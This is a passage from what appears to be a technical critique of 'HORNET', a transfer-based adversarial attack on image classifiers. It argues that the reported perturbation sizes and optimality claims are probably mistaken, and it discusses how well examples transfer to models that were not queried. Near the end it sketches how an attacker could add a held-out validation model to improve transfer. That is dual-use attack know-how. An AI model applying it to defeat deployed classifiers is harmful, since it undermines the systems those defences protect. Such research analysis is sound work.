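| Adversarial training | 0.240 | 0.005 |

If half the images fooled the adversarially trained model at a budget of 0.005 or less, and larger budgets never transferred worse, the grid should have succeeded on those images at its first step, 0.02. But its median was 0.24. For both results to hold, transfer would have to work at about 0.005, fail for most images from 0.02 upwards, and work again at around 0.24.

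A mistake in HORNET's reported sizes seems more likely. Its medians on the defended models are almost the same as its median on the source, which would make sense if some of the sizes accidentally came from the source. The minimum-norm results also suggest a mistake. DeepFool's examples had the same median size, 0.005, and fooled the adversarially trained model 0.1% of the time. PGD's direction may well be better, but it is unlikely to be good enough to raise that rate to half of all images.

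Even if the perturbation sizes are wrong, the success rates may be sound. But the optimality scores and the claim that HORNET finds small perturbations on defended models both depend on the sizes. According to the grid's figures, to fool a model on half the images, PGD from an undefended source needs a change of about 25 levels for the gradient-hiding model and 61 for the adversarially trained one. Both are far above the common budget of 8.

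### One target at a time

Wu and colleagues call HORNET's results minimum-norm transferable examples. The examples do transfer from the source to the target, but the search fits their size to that one target, and the paper reports no tests of the finished examples on a model that HORNET did not query.

Results for other query attacks suggest that transfer depends on both perturbation size and attack method. *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (2022) generated examples against one ImageNet model and tested them on another, using 200 images that both models classified correctly. The examples transferred more often at larger budgets. *DTA* (2023) ran a similar test on smaller images, and its examples usually had a success rate on other models about 26% higher than those from RayS.

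HORNET's shrinking should therefore reduce transfer to third models somewhat, though probably less than a full boundary walk would, because every candidate still comes from PGD on the source. The search already produces the two images needed to measure this reduction, its first success and its final one, which are at 8 and 5.5 levels in the invented run.

An attacker with several targets could keep the image at 8. A more careful attacker could add the stopping rule of Liu and colleagues to HORNET's search and accept a budget only if the example fools the target and passes the confidence threshold on a held-out validation model. This check would use no queries because the attacker owns the validation model.
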